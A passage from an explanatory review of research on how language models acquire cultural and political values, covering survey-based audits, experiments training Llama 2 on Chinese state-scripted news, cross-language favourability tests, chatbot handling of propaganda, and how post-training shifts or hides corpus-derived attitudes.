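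The scores also have a weakness, because the same four models decided which dimension each statement belonged to and what agreeing with it showed about that dimension. Four people checked a sample and confirmed about 95% of the links between statements and dimensions. But on three of the six dimensions, including power distance, their ratings of what agreement showed differed by more than a point on a scale from −2 to +2.

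### How much depends on wording and format

The way a survey asks a question affects people's answers too, but for models, trivial changes can matter more than nationality does for people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change in format often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

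Whether a model expresses a preference can depend on the answers it is allowed to give. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time, on a scale without a neutral option, and it again favored some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The first format shows which countries the model favors when it has to choose, which could matter if a user demands a choice, but it doesn't show that the model would express such a ranking otherwise.

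Telling a model to represent a country did not make it answer like people there. With one prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.1 times the distance between people in different countries. A prompt that software had optimised with examples reduced this to 1.9 times, so people from another country were still, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than the models were. Tao and colleagues found more encouraging results with the same kind of prompt, perhaps because their ten map questions cover much less than the 180 used here.

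The problem also affects newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question in 30 wordings and three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. To summarise the effect, they calculated this ratio for each model and question:

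noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases, the ratio was above 1, which means that one answer can't reliably distinguish a model from the group average. This casts less doubt on the Western default, because the ratio compares models only with each other. If all the models had nearly the same attitude to abortion, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would be high, however far the models were from Jordanian opinion. The friendly and combative tones also pushed the models further towards self-expression on average. The models' general region of the map is therefore fairly secure, but the results don't reliably show that one of them resembles Finland more than New Zealand.

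Neutral answers and refusals can also distort comparisons between a model's values and those of different countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for different countries, their answers clustered near the middle of nearly all six dimensions. A model that picks the middle of every scale will seem to share the values of whichever country is most moderate. Refusals depend on the topic. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, and these questions are among those that best separate countries.

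### Scenarios instead of questionnaires

One reply to these criticisms is to stop asking for opinions and present a decision. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the ten map topics into 600 scenarios. Instead of rating the importance of religion, a model has to support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A and B, one of which stands for the secular option:

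P = probability of the secular option / (probability of the secular option + probability of the traditional option)

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the letter of the secular option and 0.2 to the letter of the traditional one, P is 0.75. The order of the options is random, so a preference for the letter A largely cancels out over many scenarios.

Using scenarios instead of ordinary survey questions avoids refusals and neutral answers. On the survey questions, Llama refused up to 30% of the time, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. With scenarios, all three models tested moved further towards secular and self-expression values. The neutral survey answers had apparently made them look closer to the world average.

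Dang and colleagues also tested the scenarios on people, which few such studies do. They gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey questions and matching scenarios. For six of the ten topics, respondents' survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the scenarios. For the other four, the scenario may measure something different from the survey question, or 65 people may be too few to detect a relationship.

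Scenarios don't solve the problem of forced choice. A model with no preference between two holiday policies still gives one letter a higher probability, and small differences in wording can determine which letter that is. Reading the probabilities at least shows how close the choice was, since a model with no preference should score near 0.5. The three models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the method doesn't work on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. Researchers can instead ask those models for advice, as in Jeripity Venkata's audit, or ask them ordinary questions about people, as in Buyl and colleagues' study. Both approaches are closer to normal use, but the responses have to be judged, and so far another language model has usually done that.

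### Why GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot differ

Even a perfectly reliable audit would not show what role the corpus played in shaping a model's values. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) gave 200 prompts about individualism and power distance to GPT-4 and to a Chinese model, which they identify in their results as Baidu's ERNIE Bot. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. For acceptance of unequal power, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot scored 0.76. Each model's scores were closer to survey results from its home country than to those from the other country.

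In one prompt used by Fenech-Borg and colleagues, an engineer called Meiling has to choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for her own project, while ERNIE Bot told her to put the team first. The researchers conclude that models inherit such values from their training corpora. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, also found that ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot mostly reflected the norms of their home cultures, and linked this to the training data.

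Neither comparison can establish that link. ERNIE Bot's advice to Meiling could come from Chinese text that praises loyalty to a group, from raters at Baidu who preferred such answers during post-training, or from example answers that Baidu's staff wrote. Chinese law could also contribute, because it requires public AI services to meet official standards for their training text and answers. The developer, corpus, post-training and legal rules all differ between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, so the difference in their scores is the combined effect of all four.

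The study has other weaknesses. Fenech-Borg and colleagues did not examine either corpus, and they asked each question only once, at a setting that makes answers vary between runs. Their description of the method also does not make clear whether the Chinese model was ERNIE Bot or one from Alibaba.

Testing more models would not separate the effect of Chinese text from the effects of Chinese raters and rules as long as nearly all Chinese models combine the three. Comparing ten Chinese models with ten American ones would only give a more precise average difference. Chinese models that answer differently from ERNIE Bot are more informative. In Nguyen and Ahmad's English test, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B landed close to GPT-4o, so a Chinese developer and a good deal of Chinese text are not enough to produce the pattern seen in ERNIE Bot. Those two models may have trained on more English than ERNIE Bot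 did, or had different post-training, but the audit doesn't show which. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers have to train copies of one model on different text and keep everything else the same.

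## What experiments show about corpus text changing a model's answers

When researchers train two copies of one model on different text, the copies need the same design, starting parameters, amount of training and post-training, and they have to answer the same questions. Then

effect of the text = average score after training on text A − average score after training on text B

When researchers compare two models trained on different texts, their conclusions depend on which texts they choose. Suppose one model is trained on Chinese government news and the other on English news. If the first model praises Beijing more, the cause could be the government's wording, the Chinese language or the subjects that Chinese news covers. Training the second model on Chinese-language news about the same subjects, but not written by the government, would rule out most of the other explanations. Researchers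 should also repeat each training run, because two models trained on the same text in a different random order will differ slightly.

### Early experiments

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts ran a simple version of this test in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They trained one set of word vectors on Baidu Baike and another on Chinese Wikipedia. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. "Democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia vectors and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu ones.

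Yang and Roberts then used each set of vectors in a program that judges how positive a news headline is. The Wikipedia version gave higher scores to headlines about elections and freedom, and the Baidu version to headlines about surveillance and the Communist Party. The two encyclopedias also cover different subjects, so censorship may not explain the whole difference.

Feng, Park and colleagues continued training two models on left-leaning or right-leaning American news and Reddit posts (*From Pretraining Data to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the leaning of the added text, but mostly not far. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova trained a multilingual model further on text in different languages and measured its values with questions from the World Values Survey (*The Echoes of Multilinguality*, 2024). Text in one language could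 change the values the model expressed in another. All these models are tiny by current standards, and none was a chatbot.

### State-scripted news in a public corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough work on this question. It combines six studies, five of them about China. The third study changes a model's training text, and the other five test whether the same effect could be occurring in commercial models.

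The researchers started with two collections of state-coordinated media, their term for news that the government has scripted or selected. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to central government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought.

They then searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, the cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR, which has 189 million documents. They compared sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

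similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document 1 × sequences in document 2)

Waight and colleagues counted a news article and a web page as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2. For example, an article with 400 sequences and a page with 100 have a similarity of 0.2 if they share 40. Two research assistants read pairs just above that limit and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, so a few matches are probably accidental.

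About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was much higher among documents about politics, ranging from 3.3% to 24.0% for those that name leaders or institutions. It was highest for pages that mention plenary sessions of the Communist Party's Central Committee. For pages about football and the weather, the share was close to the corpus average.

When the researchers searched for copied text from both sources in the same way, they found twelve times as many matches for state-coordinated media as for Chinese Wikipedia. Pages from Chinese Wikipedia itself make up only 0.04% of the documents, about a fortieth of the share that matched state-coordinated media, but that comparison overstates the difference because it counts copied text anywhere on the web against pages from a single site.

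Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of the copied text. But a match doesn't show whether the page's author agrees with the state article. Most matching pages share only some passages with the article, and a blogger who quotes an official statement to mock it could also match.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

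For commercial models, Waight and colleagues looked for memorised text instead. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted the phrase as memorised if less than about 40% of the characters would need editing to turn one continuation into the other.

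The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as the rates for the ordinary phrases. About half of the memorised phrases still qualified when the limit was 20% instead of 40%.

A model could also complete a phrase it has never seen if the phrase has only one natural ending. To check this, the researchers counted how often each opening had different endings in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state openings always ended the same way, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. This made the state phrases harder to guess, so it is more likely that the models had seen them in training. But a model that has seen a phrase often enough to repeat it doesn't necessarily adopt the opinion in it.

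### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

In the third study, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters whose corpus was only 0.13% Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text:

- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
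- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length only, with any page that resembled state-coordinated media taken out

Each version trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens. To save computing time, the researchers used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to each table of them:

new table = old table + B × A

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. For a 5,120 by 5,120 table and a width of 32, B and A together have about 328,000 numbers to train instead of 26 million. A width of 8 gave much the same results.

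All the versions and a copy of the original Llama 2 with no extra Chinese text then received the same post-training on 6,706 examples, most of them in English. Every model answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer from a model with extra Chinese text was more favourable to China than the original model's answer. If the extra text had no effect, its answers would be judged more favourable in about 50% of the comparisons.

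After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80%. With 144 questions, chance could move that figure by about 7 percentage points either way, so the effect is clearly real for this model. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but less so than scripted news. Two of the questions show the kind of change involved:

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair and just? |
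|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes | Yes, under a multi-party system |

The last answer is more favourable than the original model's but misleading, since no party in China competes with the Communist Party for power. Some of the rise in favourability after training on ordinary web pages could therefore come from errors rather than praise of the government in those pages.

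The training made the model's answers more favourable to China, most strongly in Chinese. In other languages, the effect was larger the more tokens they share with Chinese. Answers in traditional Chinese changed most, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. English answers also became more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training did not simply make the model more positive about every government.

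### How far the Llama result applies

The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news is the most informative part of the experiment. Both corpora are in Chinese, come from similar newspapers and were used for training in the same way. The articles were matched by topic, but the categories were broad, such as "local politics". If the scripted articles are more often about national leaders than their matches are, subject matter explains part of the gap. The ordinary web pages were not matched by topic, and most probably have little to do with politics.

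The scripted news was also far more concentrated than it would be in real pretraining. The 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with the roughly 2 trillion that Llama 2 had already been trained on, but they came last and weren't mixed with other text. Waight and colleagues point out that models retain recent text better, so their method probably gives the scripted news extra weight. In CulturaX, other Chinese documents outnumber state-coordinated ones by more than fifty to one. A test closer to real training would mix 2% or 20% scripted news into ordinary text and measure how much of the effect remains.

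Llama 2 may also have been unusually easy to influence because it knew so little Chinese. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, but both models are old and small. The published margins of error cover differences between questions but not between training runs. Still, the repeats with another model and another LoRA setting make a lucky run unlikely to explain the results.

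Later training can weaken the effect. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the gap between the new models and the original one shrank. Commercial developers post-train on far more than 6,706 examples, in many languages, so the same text could affect a finished assistant much less than it affected the models in this experiment.

### Training from scratch

Ideally, the researchers would have retrained a large model from scratch on a changed corpus, but they describe training many models this way as "prohibitively expensive". That is true of models the size of GPT-4o, but not of small ones. Foroutan et al. and Longpre et al. trained many small models on different mixtures of languages but didn't measure values, so their results don't show whether a model trained on 60% English would judge divorce differently from one trained on 20%. Yang and Roberts trained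 word vectors from scratch on each encyclopedia, but they compared sources within one language, and word vectors are far simpler than a language model.

A test with a small model would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on corpora that are 20%, 40% and 60% English, give them identical post-training and ask each one the same questions in several languages. They could have the models choose between two options, as Dang and colleagues did, because small models are poor at explaining an opinion.

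The results would be harder to interpret, because a larger share of Chinese text brings in Chinese writers and subjects along with the language, and also improves the model's Chinese. A model trained on English pages translated into Chinese would be a useful control. If it answered like the model trained on the English originals, the content would matter more than the language. Small models' answers might also vary so much with wording that a real difference wouldn't show.

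### Chinese and English questions to commercial models

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they relied on a prediction. If a model draws mostly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, and that text includes a lot of state-coordinated media, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The first test, which was preregistered, used GPT-3.5 and human judges. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers to the same question, one originally written in Chinese and one in English. Both answers were translated into the same language so that the judges could not tell which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other countries. The 52.8% is an average over some questions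 where Chinese prompts gave more favourable answers and others where they gave less favourable ones.

The researchers extended the test to other models, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Correcting these results with human ratings changed them little. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits the explanation based on state media, since Chinese state media usually cover both governments favourably.

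The fifth study used questions from real people, taken from chatbot logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable to Xi Jinping and the Communist Party in Chinese. Such questions seem to be rare. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the logs began with a request related to Chinese politics, and nearly half of those requests asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay.

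The gap between languages doesn't prove that scripted news causes it, because many people in China write favourably about their country without instructions from the government, and censorship removes much of what the others write. Scripted news is a plausible contributor, since it raised favourability more than other Chinese text did in the Llama experiment. How much it contributes to GPT-4o's answers is unknown, because nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the model without it.

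### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Denmark. These languages suit the test because one state's media can supply much of the text about its politics, whereas Spanish or Arabic text comes from many countries. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, in English and in the national language.

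The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In the freest countries, the answers differed little, or the one in the national language was slightly more critical. Waight and colleagues suggest that competing newspapers produce more negative news.

Models might simply be more polite in languages they know less well, so the researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear in the answers to those questions. The original pattern mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison. However, the study shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and to have less text online, and their citizens may hold different views of their governments.

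Waight and colleagues expect any institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases and writes in a language with little other text. Their smaller study of official vaccination schedules suggested that health authorities can influence answers too, so the mechanism doesn't depend on deception or politics.

### The same tests on 2026 models

The *Nature* audits mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated three of the six studies on newer ones. The models in its *Cross-National Audit* include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Messing, a team member, press freedom and favourable answers correlate at −0.89 in current models, and every model is still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The pattern has persisted through two years of development, including safety work.

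For most of the new models, the team averaged the ratings of six language models instead of using one judge, which should make the scores more reliable. It also dropped questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study kept them. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If it refused the most sensitive ones, its score covers only the less sensitive questions.

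Messing also reports that newer models complete state phrases far more often than the older ones. This is not surprising, since larger models generally memorise more. But part of the increase could come from the method, because the team gave the new models a different prompt and, according to its *Memorization Evidence* page, let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models, in both languages. For this ranking, Messing used the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common for ranking chess players. It gives each model a strength s so that

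P(model i is judged more favourable than model j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

and chooses the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. DeepSeek's English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". A large share of Chinese text can't easily explain why a model uses such phrases in English when others don't. DeepSeek's choice of sources, its post-training and the Chinese rules on training data and answers could all contribute.

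The new results confirm that the differences between languages persist. But the team did not repeat the Llama experiment on a 2026 model, so the direct evidence that scripted text causes such differences still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

### Text that chatbots find by web search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which adds pages to the prompt but does not change the model's parameters. A chatbot can therefore repeat a government's claim because it was in the corpus or because a search just found it. GPT-3.5 had no search in the audits above, so its answers had to come from training. Tests of chatbots as people use them usually measure the effects of both together.

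A developer can block a website from search results in minutes, but removing its influence from a trained model may require new training. Researchers can separate the effects of search and training by asking the same question with search on and off, or by asking about events after the model's training data ends.

Tests of chatbots with web search disagree about how often they repeat state claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, covers stories that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media ignore. One was the capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. The shares below are calculated from GDI's figures:

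| What the answer did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without a judgment | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

GDI reports that both models repeated the claim in about 70% of these answers, but most of Claude's answers that did so also warned the reader. Its answer about Volnoye reasonably attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral was less consistent. Over eight attempts at the same question, its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

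NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions in English about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the story was true, for instance by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots corrected the story about three quarters of the time, and they failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results.

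In a much larger test, summarised in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about the war. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

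These results conflict less than they seem to. GDI deliberately chose topics with almost no reliable coverage, and it counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer warned against it. Greene and Shapiro used a much wider range of questions and measured agreement. If 5% of questions were on topics with almost no reliable coverage, and models agreed with the Kremlin on 30% of those and 5% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 6%, which is compatible with both studies. NPR cites a working paper with a similar explanation, in which AI tools made more errors when unreliable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

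The stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the village claim dates from July 2026. Many of these stories are probably too recent to have been in the models' corpora, so the tests mainly measure how well chatbots handle search results. The tests don't contradict the *Nature* findings, which concern a general attitude towards a government rather than belief in a particular false story. A chatbot could correct every false story about Taiwan and still describe the Communist Party more warmly in Chinese than in English.

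Search can also make a chatbot less reliable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' rate of false answers doubled within a year. During that year, chatbots gained web access and also began declining fewer questions, so the audit can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Counting refusals as failures can be misleading. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves a false claim uncorrected but doesn't spread it, and the refusal could easily come from a filter or post-training rather than the corpus.

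GDI also tested whether blocking unreliable sites helps. Giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude cut the number of answers that drew on those sites from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim was similar with and without the list (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit. If the result holds, the claims probably also appeared on sites outside the list. Similarly, most of the state-coordinated text in CulturaX came from pages that are not known government or news sites.

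## How later training changes what the corpus put in

Post-training in Chinese weakened the effect of scripted news on Llama 2. Later training can also strengthen a tendency that came from the corpus, or hide it behind neutral answers and refusals. Each stage brings in different people's judgments.

### What each stage adds

In instruction tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. The model tends to learn the attitudes of the source of those answers, which is often another company's model.

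In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The raters may be contractors who follow the developer's guidelines, or another language model. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A setting called β controls how strongly this training resists change. In the ideal case the result is

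new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose users ask whether newlyweds should live with the husband's parents. Before preference tuning, a model recommends it 50% of the time, gives a balanced answer 30% of the time and advises against it 20% of the time. If raters give balanced answers a reward of 1 and the others 0, and β is 0.5, these shares become 17%, 76% and 7%. The model now looks neutral, but when it does take a side, it still recommends living with the parents two and a half times as often as it advises against it. Raters who favoured independence could reverse that lean. If raters always choose between answers that take the same side and differ only in style, the lean stays as it was.

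Many developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. No rater judges the answers, but the developer chooses the tasks, and few of them concern family or religion.

### How much culture the later data contains

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, measured how often cultural subjects come up at each stage. The team, from the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had a language model tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The tags covered cultural content (such as customs, festivals, preferences and stereotypes), subject, place and language. Six of the datasets were:

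| Dataset | Type | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining text in 80 languages | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction examples | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference ratings | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning examples | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction examples from volunteers | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline, but the cultural share is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. Real users also bring up culture about twice as often as it appears in the instruction examples.

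The cultural share drops from 65% in the CulturaX sample to 12% in the Dolci sample, and a little over half of this drop comes from a change in subjects. Mathematics makes up less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample and 42% of the Dolci sample. If every subject had the same cultural share in Dolci as in CulturaX, Dolci's overall share would be about 35%. The rest of the drop happens within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 88% to 49%.

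Some of that remaining drop may come from the method. The team tagged whole web pages in CulturaX but only users' prompts in the later datasets, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line prompt. The CulturaX sample also has 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, so it gives small languages far more weight than a real training run would.

Tagging only prompts matters even more for values. The prompt "How do I tell my parents I don't want to get married?" mentions no culture, but the example answer could be based entirely on American norms. The 12% therefore measures how often prompts in the instruction data are about a cultural subject, not how much the data shapes a model's attitudes.

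People also disagree about what counts as cultural. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among three human annotators on the cultural tags ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language. They agreed much more on places. The tagging model's agreement with the human majority on the cultural tags ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Errors in the cultural tags could explain the gap between 12% and 18%, but they can't easily explain the fall from 65% to under 1%.

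When Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset one at a time, it kept covering more places, but the dataset's cultural share soon stopped rising. Adding translations widens coverage less than adding languages does. Aya's 68% suggests that who writes the examples matters more than how many languages they are in. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that collecting such data from communities is expensive on a large scale.

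### Comparing base models with finished assistants

The tags describe the data, not its effect on a model. To measure the effect, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training. They used 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered, and compared each model's probabilities for the options with the answers in each country. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to Americans than to people elsewhere, in percentage points:

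| Compared with | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

All the models were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before post-training, and closer to American opinion after it. The earlier result doesn't necessarily mean that the base models held Nigerian views, because a base model that spreads its probability almost evenly over the options will resemble whichever population is most divided. Post-training hardly changed the models' agreement with the United States relative to their agreement with Germany and Australia.

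Instruction tuning also widened a gap between kinds of English. In a game where the model had to guess a secret word from a conversation, the Mistral base model did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Tuning it on one set of instruction examples raised its accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference tuning changed these results much less.

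In one case, though, the base model's tendencies survived preference tuning. The reward model used to train the assistant Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll. Yet Starling itself ranked countries almost exactly as its Mistral base model did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines how a model answers questions that preference tuning never covers. But they ranked countries by how predictable sentences such as "France has the best flag" were to the model, so the rankings may partly reflect how common each country's name is in the corpus.

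These models date from 2023. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran the later stages themselves on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals they asked 550 open questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Their measure for each stance is

drift = share of answers after training − share of answers before training

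Instruction tuning had a large and early effect. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within a tenth of the training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the share of supportive answers rose by 0.15 and the neutral share hardly changed. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. The developers built both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach opinions.

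Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two popular datasets changed little, because most of the paired answers differed in style rather than stance. But in their own results on climate change, two of the three algorithms raised the share of supportive answers by 0.20 and 0.27, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

They then wrote 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When training treated the supportive answers as better, the share of supportive answers on immigration rose by 0.53 with the DPO algorithm and by 0.15 with SimPO. It did not rise with PPO, which uses a reward model and a penalty weighted by β. PPO changed the model more when β was smaller.

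*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a project from the MATS research training programme, followed Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of training. Its test has 43,960 requests, each setting two of 265 values against each other, such as "playfulness & humor" and "trauma responsiveness". Olmo's ranking of these values changed most in instruction tuning and preference tuning, and least in reinforcement learning, which used only tasks whose results can be checked. Values related to safety rose in the instruction stage and fell in the preference stage. Part of this shift is a change in how often the model refuses, because for some values the test's best answer is usually a refusal. The researchers built a second version of the test without refusals, and the values still tended to move together.

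The studies probably disagree about preference tuning because they used different preference data. Most of the standard pairs that Bhatia and colleagues used had no consistent lean, so a model could learn little from them. Olmo's pairs seem to have rewarded compliance over refusal, and the model learned that preference. The studies also measured different things: agreement with national surveys, stances on political topics, and priorities such as caution or humour. The choice of examples and pairs therefore seems to matter more than the training stage. None of these studies varied the corpus while keeping post-training fixed, so they can't show how much of the corpus's influence survives post-training.

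### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused at most 3% of the time. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

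Chinese models also omitted facts or got them wrong. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one model described lawful management of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers contained none of the key facts, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

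Pan and Xu tested whether the refusals came from gaps in the corpus or from later training and filters by asking the same questions in English, which has plenty of uncensored text on these subjects. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese text therefore can't explain most of the refusals.

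On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones, so they aren't just weaker or more cautious in general. This comparison is less helpful for separating the effects of later training from those of the corpus, because censors mainly remove text about the sensitive topics, and the resulting gap in the corpus would produce the same pattern.

Invented answers are better evidence than refusals that text was missing from the corpus. A model trained on little text about Liu Xiaobo is likely to guess, as it would about any obscure person, while a polite refusal is much more likely to come from later training or a separate filter. However, a model can also learn to evade a question.

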